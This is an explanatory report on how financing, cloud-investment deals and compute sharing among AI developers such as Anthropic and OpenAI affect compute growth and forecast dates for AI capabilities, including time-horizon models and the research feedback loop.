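# Financing and compute sharing in AI development, and their effect on the timeline to advanced AI

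## What the money pays for and where it comes from

Most companies that build advanced AI need more computing power than they can buy with their own income. They make up the difference by selling shares, borrowing, taking money from their chip suppliers, or using machines that somebody else owns. How much sooner or later would advanced AI arrive if a developer could raise more or less money, or borrow someone else's chips?

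Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, reports in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that the largest developers now plan deployments costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits and perhaps more than they could raise by themselves. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and disclosed its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found that the company had committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future capacity, some of it under twenty-year contracts. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion.

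### Compute and its uses

Compute is the computing power used for AI, which comes from chips, the data centers that hold them and the electricity they use. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second, so 100,000 H100s working for 100 days at 40% of that peak perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

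Training sets a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data and correcting it as it goes. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do tasks. A good deal of compute goes to work that comes before the final training run of a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists this work: experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data (training material that models write), testing ideas, and training whole models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. This is an outsider's estimate for one company in one year, though Denain and Wu saw the same pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and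 Z.ai, after those companies listed their shares.

A company that already knows which ideas worked can skip much of the search and reproduce a leading developer's result for a fraction of the original cost. A billion dollars probably speeds the arrival of a new capability more if it goes to a developer still searching at the frontier than if it goes to a company repeating known results.

Not all of a developer's compute goes to research. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, broke down Anthropic's compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude cost at least $5.93 billion by the magazine's estimate, and free access for users made up the small remainder. Anthropic runs all of this from one shared pool of compute, does not disclose how it divides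 it, and reports that customers want more than it can supply. Extra compute could easily go to those customers, in which case it would help research only through the revenue it brings in.

### What a gigawatt contains and costs

Builders measure a data center's size in watts. The largest sites are now close to a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). As of November 2026, the largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips.

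In an AI data centre, the AI chips sit in servers, along with ordinary processors, storage and the links between them. Switches connect the servers into a cluster. The site's power goes to this equipment and to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The owner also needs land, a building, substations and fibre cables.

Epoch AI has modelled a typical American data centre filled with Nvidia GB200 servers, with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment. The whole site draws 1.14 watts for every watt that reaches the equipment, runs at 71% of capacity and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity bill is therefore about $0.6 billion a year, which is small next to the price of the hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that such a site needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. When the upfront spending is spread over the working life of the equipment,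 with a charge for the capital, the total comes to $8.5 billion a year, 60% of it for servers. Running costs are only about a tenth of that total, and the owner has to raise nearly all the rest before the first model trains, which is why the terms of finance matter so much in this industry.

Published prices for a gigawatt of data center capacity differ several-fold, mostly because they include different costs. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives an older price for the facility alone and adds the chips separately. One Epoch AI figure includes both, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else per gigawatt of server power.

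| Published cost of one gigawatt | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $10 billion | The facility without chips | Asterisk |
| About $30 billion | The facility and its chips, at older prices | Asterisk |
| $38 billion | All up-front spending, per gigawatt of computing equipment | Epoch AI |
| $44 billion | All up-front spending, per gigawatt of server power | Epoch AI |
| $8.5 billion a year | Up-front spending spread over the equipment's life, plus running costs | Epoch AI |

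The yearly figure is also the least certain, because it depends on how long the servers stay useful. Epoch AI gets about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A tenant sees only the rent, not these prices, and the press usually reports rent as a total over the whole contract. Anthropic has begun to lease data centers of its own through partners, and Forlini reports that the rent for them is $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year.

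Money also takes time to become compute. Epoch AI puts the construction of a gigawatt-scale site at about two years.

### Who pays

Profits are the largest source, since the big cloud companies can build with cash from their older businesses. Companies also raise money from outside investors by selling shares. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, and that of SpaceX, which also builds AI data centers, raised $75 billion in June, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Companies borrow too, and five large technology firms sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Firms that sell developers chips or cloud services also provide them with money or credit. For Anthropic, Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the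 chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Governments fund national computers and grants of machine time for researchers. Some projects pay contributors in crypto tokens for lending their machines to a shared training run.

AI developers fund little of their spending from their own profits so far. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but still had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Some companies also have several roles at once. Amazon and Google, for example, own part of Anthropic, rent computers to it, resell its models and compete with it.

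The industry's spending is usually measured by the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft, although this includes some buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. The four spent $257.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $496.7 billion in the same months of 2026, according to a Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Their operations produced $498 billion of cash in those months of 2026, just enough to cover the spending. As of October 30, 2026, their combined plans for the full year came to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The top of the range had been $745 billion in July, but Microsoft had since cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it was short of money. Bank of America expects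 the large cloud companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, LaC News24 reported in early November 2026. At that level they would spend about $163 billion more than they take in.

### From dollars to compute

One rule connects the spending to the machines:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Growth in the compute sold equals, by definition, growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar, as long as all three describe the same chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of world spending on AI chips, in constant 2025 dollars, total about $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, so spending grew 1.63 times. The average dollar bought 1.91 times as much computing performance in 2025 as in 2024. The compute sold in 2025 was therefore about 3.1 times the compute sold in 2024.

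Better chips contributed more to the growth in compute sold in 2025 than extra spending did. If buyers had spent no more in 2025 than in 2024, the compute sold would still have nearly doubled, provided the same chips had come out at the same prices. It is hard to know whether they would have. Nvidia's margins are high, so weaker demand might have forced it to cut prices, and the same money would then have bought more compute. But large orders pay for the development of the next chip, so a lasting fall in spending could have slowed the improvement in chips.

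Compute per dollar barely improved from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That year was unusual, as the average improvement since 2023 is 1.49 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of chips sold has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. Dividing that by 1.49 implies that spending grows about 1.7 times a year. These figures count chips when they are sold and assume they run at their theoretical peak speed. Some chips sit unused for months until a building is ready, and none reaches its peak speed in ordinary work.

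A single developer's compute can grow much faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half, so a developer with new money can expand by taking a larger share of existing chips. This partly explains how the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, though longer training runs and better chips also helped. For timing, this means a financing deal can transform one company's position while the number of chips in the world hardly changes.

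### Which date, and compared with what

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will first reach a stated level of ability, and people who argue about timelines often have different levels in mind. One measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Bengio, Clare and colleagues used a similar measure in the second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), writing that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Such figures go out of date within months, but anyone can check them, and forecasters can give a specific date for the horizon to reach a week or a month.

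Another milestone is the automated coder, a system that can take over an AI company's programming work. It attracts attention because it could speed up the research that produces its successors. The most distant of the usual milestones is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no common definition, so a date for it means little unless the definition is given. One forecaster means a system that matches most professionals at work done on a computer, and another means a system that also handles physical jobs. Their dates can be many years apart even if they agree about the technology.

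A gigawatt site that a company orders today opens in about two years, so it cannot speed up any AI milestone reached before then. For later milestones, the effect of financing depends on whether compute still limits how fast AI progresses. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically. A given sum of money would move the date of a milestone by a different amount in each case.

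The counterfactual delay of an arrangement is how much later a capability would arrive if the arrangement did not exist and everyone had adjusted to its absence. That adjustment can make the delay much shorter. For example, in November 2026 Nvidia was due to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock as part of the share offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. At $38 billion a gigawatt, that sum would build about a quarter of a one-gigawatt data center. But investors had placed orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer. Orders in a popular offering overstate real demand, since buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of their order ask for more. Even if real demand was much lower than the orders, other investors would probably have replaced Nvidia, and Anthropic would have had about the same money. The counterfactual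 delay from losing this purchase is then close to zero.

A ban on all share sales by AI developers would differ from blocking a single deal, because no other buyer could step in. Developers would have to borrow more, sell themselves to a cloud company or build less, and only building less would clearly reduce the compute in use. So the effect of lost funding on compute depends heavily on whether the loss is a single deal, one company's access to money, or a whole kind of finance.

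The effect of rented chips on the arrival of advanced AI is also the difference between what the chips do for the company renting them and what they would have done for someone else. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic agreed to deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Without those deals, SpaceX might have rented the chips to another company or used them for its own models, and Anthropic might have found machines elsewhere at a higher price. Estimating the effect in months also requires a formula that links compute to capability.

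## How a change in computing growth shifts the date of a capability

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of software task they can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 this time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute that developers spent on research also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses these two trends to build a formula in which the time horizon grows half as fast if research compute grows half as fast.

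### From compute to time horizon

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | The 50% time horizon, in minutes |
| C | Training compute, in FLOP |
| E | Experimental compute, the FLOP that go to testing ideas |
| A | Algorithmic efficiency: if A doubles, half the training compute gives the same result |
| F | The function that turns A × C into a time horizon |
| λ | How strongly extra experimental compute speeds up the discovery of better algorithms |
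| β | How quickly better algorithms become harder to find as A rises |
| t | Time, in years |

The model begins with the time horizon:

Y = F(A × C)

The product A × C is effective compute. A developer can raise it by using more machines or by finding methods that get more out of each machine. Whitfill and colleagues do not assume a particular form for F.

They then need an account of where better algorithms come from, and they take one that economists use for research in general:

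dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This percentage rises with more experiments and falls as A grows, because the easier ideas have already been found. If a developer's experimental compute stopped growing, its algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

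When experimental compute (E) grows steadily, the two forces settle into a balance in which A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that at recent growth rates half of any gap from this balance closes within months, so they ignore the adjustment period.

One more quantity completes the argument. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at γ times the combined growth rates of C and A. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, both grow as fast as the total, and the result is:

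growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Inside the brackets, the 1 is the direct effect of larger training runs and λ/β is the indirect effect of better algorithms.

The rule only works if γ stays the same as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because horizon and compute have both historically grown at constant rates, and γ is the ratio of those rates. If γ is constant, F is a power law, meaning that every doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

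However, two straight lines on a chart are weak evidence that one trend causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew exponentially in those years, as did much else in the industry. The claim that compute drives the horizon comes from the two equations that Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

### A test on two families of models

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of models that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family the training methods are nearly the same, so A stays fixed while C varies. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope in both families. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

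A single slope fitted all 30 data points with an R² of 0.906, meaning that it accounts for 90.6% of the variation within the groups of points. The trend levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the largest model short of data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error, and the R² rose to 0.949. A curve that flattens at the top fits better still, with an R² of 0.972.

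The slope is about 0.45, so with algorithms held fixed, doubling the training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much compute. The slope is imprecise. When Whitfill and colleagues used it to estimate how fast algorithms improve, they got 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37 times.

They describe the evidence as consistent with the theory but not decisive. A larger gap for questions about money is that the test holds algorithms fixed, so it cannot show whether more experimental compute produces better algorithms. OpenAI's final training runs used only a small part of its research compute, so this untested link applies to most of what the money buys.

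A power law also treats every doubling of task length as an equally large step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this by recalculating the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The power law looks reasonable for today's longer tasks, but a growth rate from the years when horizons were rising towards 30 minutes probably overstates how much the same effort would lengthen them now.

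### The forecast and what has overtaken it

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate.

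The slowdown moved the projected arrival of one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks were projected to arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability was only about two years, but it grew to seven when Whitfill and colleagues used the curve that flattens at the top.

A slowdown delays more distant milestones by more because only the doublings after it begins take longer. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so when the slowdown begins, it needs more doublings to reach a given length.

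These dates are now outdated, because OpenAI's reported spending plans have risen several times since September 2025 and time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling that the forecast extrapolated. METR's earlier chart showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

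The faster doubling raises doubts about the rule as well as the dates. With a doubling time of four months instead of seven, the horizon grows 1.75 times as fast. If the rule held throughout, the growth of research compute must have sped up by the same factor. If compute growth did not speed up that much, then γ or something else in the formula changed. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, offers one explanation. From 2024, developers rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. That expansion must slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute, and the doubling time might then lengthen again.

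AI could reach a month-long horizon on METR's tasks well before it can do a month of ordinary research work, so a date forecast for the first may be too early for the second. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work. The length of task that AI could handle at 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

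### A worked example

A working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, is 10.4 times as long as a 16-hour time horizon. Successors to a model with a 16-hour horizon would therefore reach a working month after about 3.4 doublings, which take 13.5 months at four months per doubling. If compute growth halves on the first day, the rule gives eight months per doubling and a wait of 27 months.

| Growth of research compute, compared with trend | Doubling time of the horizon | Wait for a 167-hour horizon | Delay |
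|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 13.5 months | None |
| Three quarters | 5.3 months | 18 months | 4.5 months |
| Half | 8 months | 27 months | 13.5 months |
| One quarter | 16 months | 54 months | 40.5 months |

The delay depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve. With the older seven-month doubling time, halving the growth of compute would delay a capability by almost 24 months instead of 13.5. The delays in the table are slightly too long because they assume that algorithmic progress slows immediately, while in the model it takes some months to slow.

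When the slowdown starts matters even more. If compute growth halves a year from now, three of the 3.4 doublings will already have happened, and the delay shrinks to about six weeks. Cancelling a data center that would open in two years would not delay this milestone, but losing access to rented chips that are already running could.

Most financing deals raise or lower a developer's compute, which then grows at the same rate as before. The same equations apply, and the shift in the date does not depend on the values of λ, β or γ. A developer that always has half the compute it would otherwise have had follows the same path, one doubling time later. If all research compute grows fivefold a year, as training compute for leading models has, it doubles every 5.2 months. Having half as much then puts the developer about five months behind, and having 10% more puts it about three weeks ahead. If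 compute grew only 2.5 times a year, the extra 10% would put the developer more than five weeks ahead.

These figures hold only if the developer keeps the extra 10% year after year. A deal that only brings forward a purchase the developer would have made anyway shifts the date less.

### When AI does the research

Experimental compute is the only growing outside input in the equation for algorithms. The equation leaves out both human and AI researchers, so it does not allow a better model to speed up the search for better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes a software feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, without more hardware. If that loop is strong, a cut in compute growth delays progress by much less than the table shows.

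The paper does include a version of the calculation with human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6 times a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, and the wait in the worked example falls from 27 months to 25. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly compared with compute. AI labour can grow much faster than staff numbers, since a developer can run more copies of a model and each new model is more capable than the last.

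How much that labour achieves depends on whether it can replace experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute then makes progress 3.5 times as fast. If labour and experiments are instead needed in roughly fixed proportions, the extra researchers mostly wait for chips and the gain soon reaches a ceiling. Economists have tried to measure which case is closer to reality, but the results are inconclusive.

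A forecaster at the AI Futures Project gives a reason to expect AI labour to substitute for some computing. Developers today choose research that suits a shortage of researchers and a good supply of chips. With abundant AI labour, they could move to problems that need more thought and fewer experiments. However, Epoch AI's *The future of AI* points out that limits on running research in parallel could hold progress back even after AI has automated research. However many virtual researchers there are, they cannot start the next experiment until they know the result of the last one.

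Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the feedback loop in AI research must be to sustain itself. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. The strength of each link is the percentage change in one quantity when the one before it rises by 1%. If the three strengths multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in compute or staff.

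They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. They estimated that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must then raise research productivity by about 15% (1% ÷ 0.065).

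Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Over about the same period, the company's engineers went from no clear benefit to reporting that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point lower. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was growing, so the latest models may add more per point.

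The proportionality rule holds when the loop is below the threshold. Better models contribute research effort, so the same compute produces more progress, but if growth in compute and staff halves, long-run progress in these equations still halves. Above the threshold, the rule fails because progress no longer needs compute to grow. While the loop is strengthening, progress could speed up for a time even as compute growth slows.

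Some evidence suggests that AI's contribution to AI development is growing. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

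The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer once Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

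Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate input. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to buy them more machines, since they would otherwise run out of capacity to test their ideas. When Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If that is right, the loop at Anthropic still depends heavily on hardware and the money to pay for it. The argument holds only if Anthropic did expand its experimental compute in step with its researchers' productivity.

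Better algorithms may also be useful only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the initial stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms help only developers with enough training compute to use them. An automated laboratory could then discover methods faster than it could use them, and slower growth in compute would delay progress by more than the proportionality rule implies.

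Whitfill and colleagues also take compute growth as given, although it partly depends on how well the models perform. A better model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the next round of compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this financial loop in their equations and expect it to work more slowly than the software loop. A funding cut can therefore compound, because weaker models earn less and make it harder to raise more money.

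### Compute growth in timeline models

Forecasters who predict when AI will automate coding have to assume how fast compute will grow. The AI Futures Project simulates the leading developer, which uses compute for both training runs and experiments. In its model, growth in compute and staff slows over time, because the project expects developers to reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy.

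These assumptions move its dates by years. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, the median case for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger system than the automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters attributed about one year of that change to slower growth in compute and staff, and about another year to counting experimental compute as an input, which their earlier model had left out. About two years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Because compute and staff changed together, these figures don't show the effect of compute alone.

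The forecast date depends at least as much on the assumed shape of the time-horizon trend. The group prefers a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less effort than the last. Assuming ordinary exponential growth instead moved one forecaster's date for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. With exponential growth and a four-month doubling time, the date was 2030.

Partly because of this sensitivity, in August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates revenue, and the other how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the second method, one forecaster puts the present speed-up at 2 times and the level that marks an automated coder at 20 times. The gain above 1 doubles every five months, so the speed-up reaches 20 times in about 21 months, around May 2028. In the full model, slower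 compute growth can lengthen the doubling time. All three methods gave similar dates, although the same people chose the inputs for each.

The group had not updated its compute figures since December 2025, and one of the forecasters now expects more spending on AI infrastructure than they did then. The model now simulates the leading developer's training run explicitly, which lets the group estimate the effect of a policy that cuts compute. All the group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out any delay governments impose.

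Forecasters disagree about when compute growth will slow. The *Compute Forecast* for the AI 2027 scenario projected that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that exponential growth can probably continue until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why it might not. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that without that success, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050. An automated coder that arrives in 2028 would not be affected by such a slowdown, but one that still needs several doublings of compute in 2030 could be delayed by many years.

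## Investment paid partly in cloud computing, and what developers spent it on

By 2017 the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, believed they needed billions of dollars of compute, but they had nothing to sell. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's investor and its supplier of compute. Amazon, Google and several chipmakers have since made similar deals, in which the developer returns part of the money to the investor as payment for compute.

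### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI opened in late 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to an account that OpenAI (2024) published during a lawsuit with Elon Musk, another founder. Musk thought $100 million would look hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. He urged the others to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. OpenAI announced $1 billion, but the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

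In early 2017, OpenAI's founders tried to work out how much compute artificial general intelligence might take. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a charity could raise. By the end of that year the founders, including Musk, agreed to set up a for-profit company that could offer investors a return, but they could not agree on who would control it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive job, and he held back his donations while they argued. The investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. He left in February 2018, and that December he told the others by email that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

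*OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports one side of a legal dispute, Musk's complaint that OpenAI had in effect become a subsidiary of Microsoft. Emails that came out later in the case confirm that the founders quarrelled over control, though Musk was not the only founder the others distrusted. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, warned Musk in September 2017 that his plan could make him a dictator, and told Altman in the same email that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement.

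The other sources of money were small or doubtful. Altman considered selling a new cryptocurrency, which Musk opposed. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, might have given more if OpenAI had remained a charity. Altman mentioned $100 million, which would have covered a few weeks of a budget of billions a year.

### What Microsoft's money bought

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and had put in $13.75 billion by October 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). OpenAI agreed to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and to use no other cloud provider. In May 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built solely for OpenAI and said it was among the five largest publicly known. OpenAI's public code suggests that its engineers were still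 switching to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after Microsoft's first investment.

From then on, OpenAI trained its models on machines that Microsoft owned. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run in 2024 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days on a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and taking the middle of each range, the run would have cost about $480 million, about three and a half times what OpenAI's charity had collected from all its donors.

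In return, Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's profits, capped at a reported $92 billion, and the use of its models. By March 2023, GPT-4 was running in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Later that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, compute and data to do it.

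It seems unlikely that anyone other than another cloud company would have funded OpenAI in 2019. Donors had given roughly $135 million in total, and the founders had already turned down Tesla. Without a cloud company's investment, OpenAI's work on large models would probably have been delayed by years. The delay to AI as a whole is much less certain. Google had the money and the researchers to build such models itself, but we can only guess how soon it would have done so without OpenAI as a competitor.

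### How the exchange works

Amazon's first deal with Anthropic, in September 2023, is a simple example. Amazon agreed to buy shares for up to $4 billion, and Anthropic signed a contract to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. As Anthropic used the computers, Amazon billed it and recorded the payments, up to $4 billion in total, as revenue. Amazon's only expense against that revenue was the cost of supplying the machines. The share purchase did not count as an expense, because Amazon received an asset for its cash. Some cloud companies pay for part of their investment in credits, which a developer can spend only on that company's machines.

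Amazon also kept the shares, which carry no votes but rise in value if Anthropic does well, and could offer the Claude models to its cloud customers. Anthropic agreed to train on Trainium, an Amazon-designed chip, and to help develop later versions, so Amazon gained a demanding test customer for hardware that competes with Nvidia's.

The FTC staff call this "circular spending". They point out that the investor is largely investing computer time, which limits what it can lose. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that if its partner defaulted, it could rent the machines to others or use them itself. Another company claimed publicly that separate teams had decided on the investment and the cloud contract. But internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one listed the spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

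Google invested $550 million in Anthropic in early 2023 and agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion more. Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. The larger pledges from Amazon and Google came to $6 billion, and Anthropic spent much of that money on their computers, according to The Indian Express.

These sums were large compared with what Anthropic was spending at the time. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. At that rate, $6 billion would have lasted almost 14 years, and Google's money alone nearly six years. Losing one of the two investors would therefore have delayed Anthropic little at first, while losing both would have been far more serious. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, a rate at which $6 billion would have lasted less than two months.

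### Who got the chips

The FTC staff used internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that cover the period up to September 2024. They removed most names to protect trade secrets and reached no conclusion about whether the deals were legal. Their evidence on access to chips is the most directly relevant to the speed of AI development.

In 2023 chips were so scarce that developers reported waiting months to rent them from the large clouds. One cloud company complained internally of hoarding and wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its chips. A cloud company also wrote that year that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed many chips for a short time and could not sign long contracts. Some partners received much larger discounts than certain advertised ones, but the staff could not tell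 whether other large customers had privately negotiated equally good terms.

During a shortage like this, a partnership mostly affects who gets the chips and hardly changes the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic were working at the frontier, so giving them priority probably made new capabilities arrive sooner. It also delayed the start-ups. Some of them might have found methods that the leaders missed, but nobody can measure that loss.

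An exclusive deal can also slow the developer it favours. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity. In October 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's leaders had complained that Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. A developer in that position cannot easily switch clouds, because Amazon's and Google's own chips are available only through their clouds, and moving between types of chip means rewriting the software that runs on them. Anthropic avoided some of this risk by using several clouds, and chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

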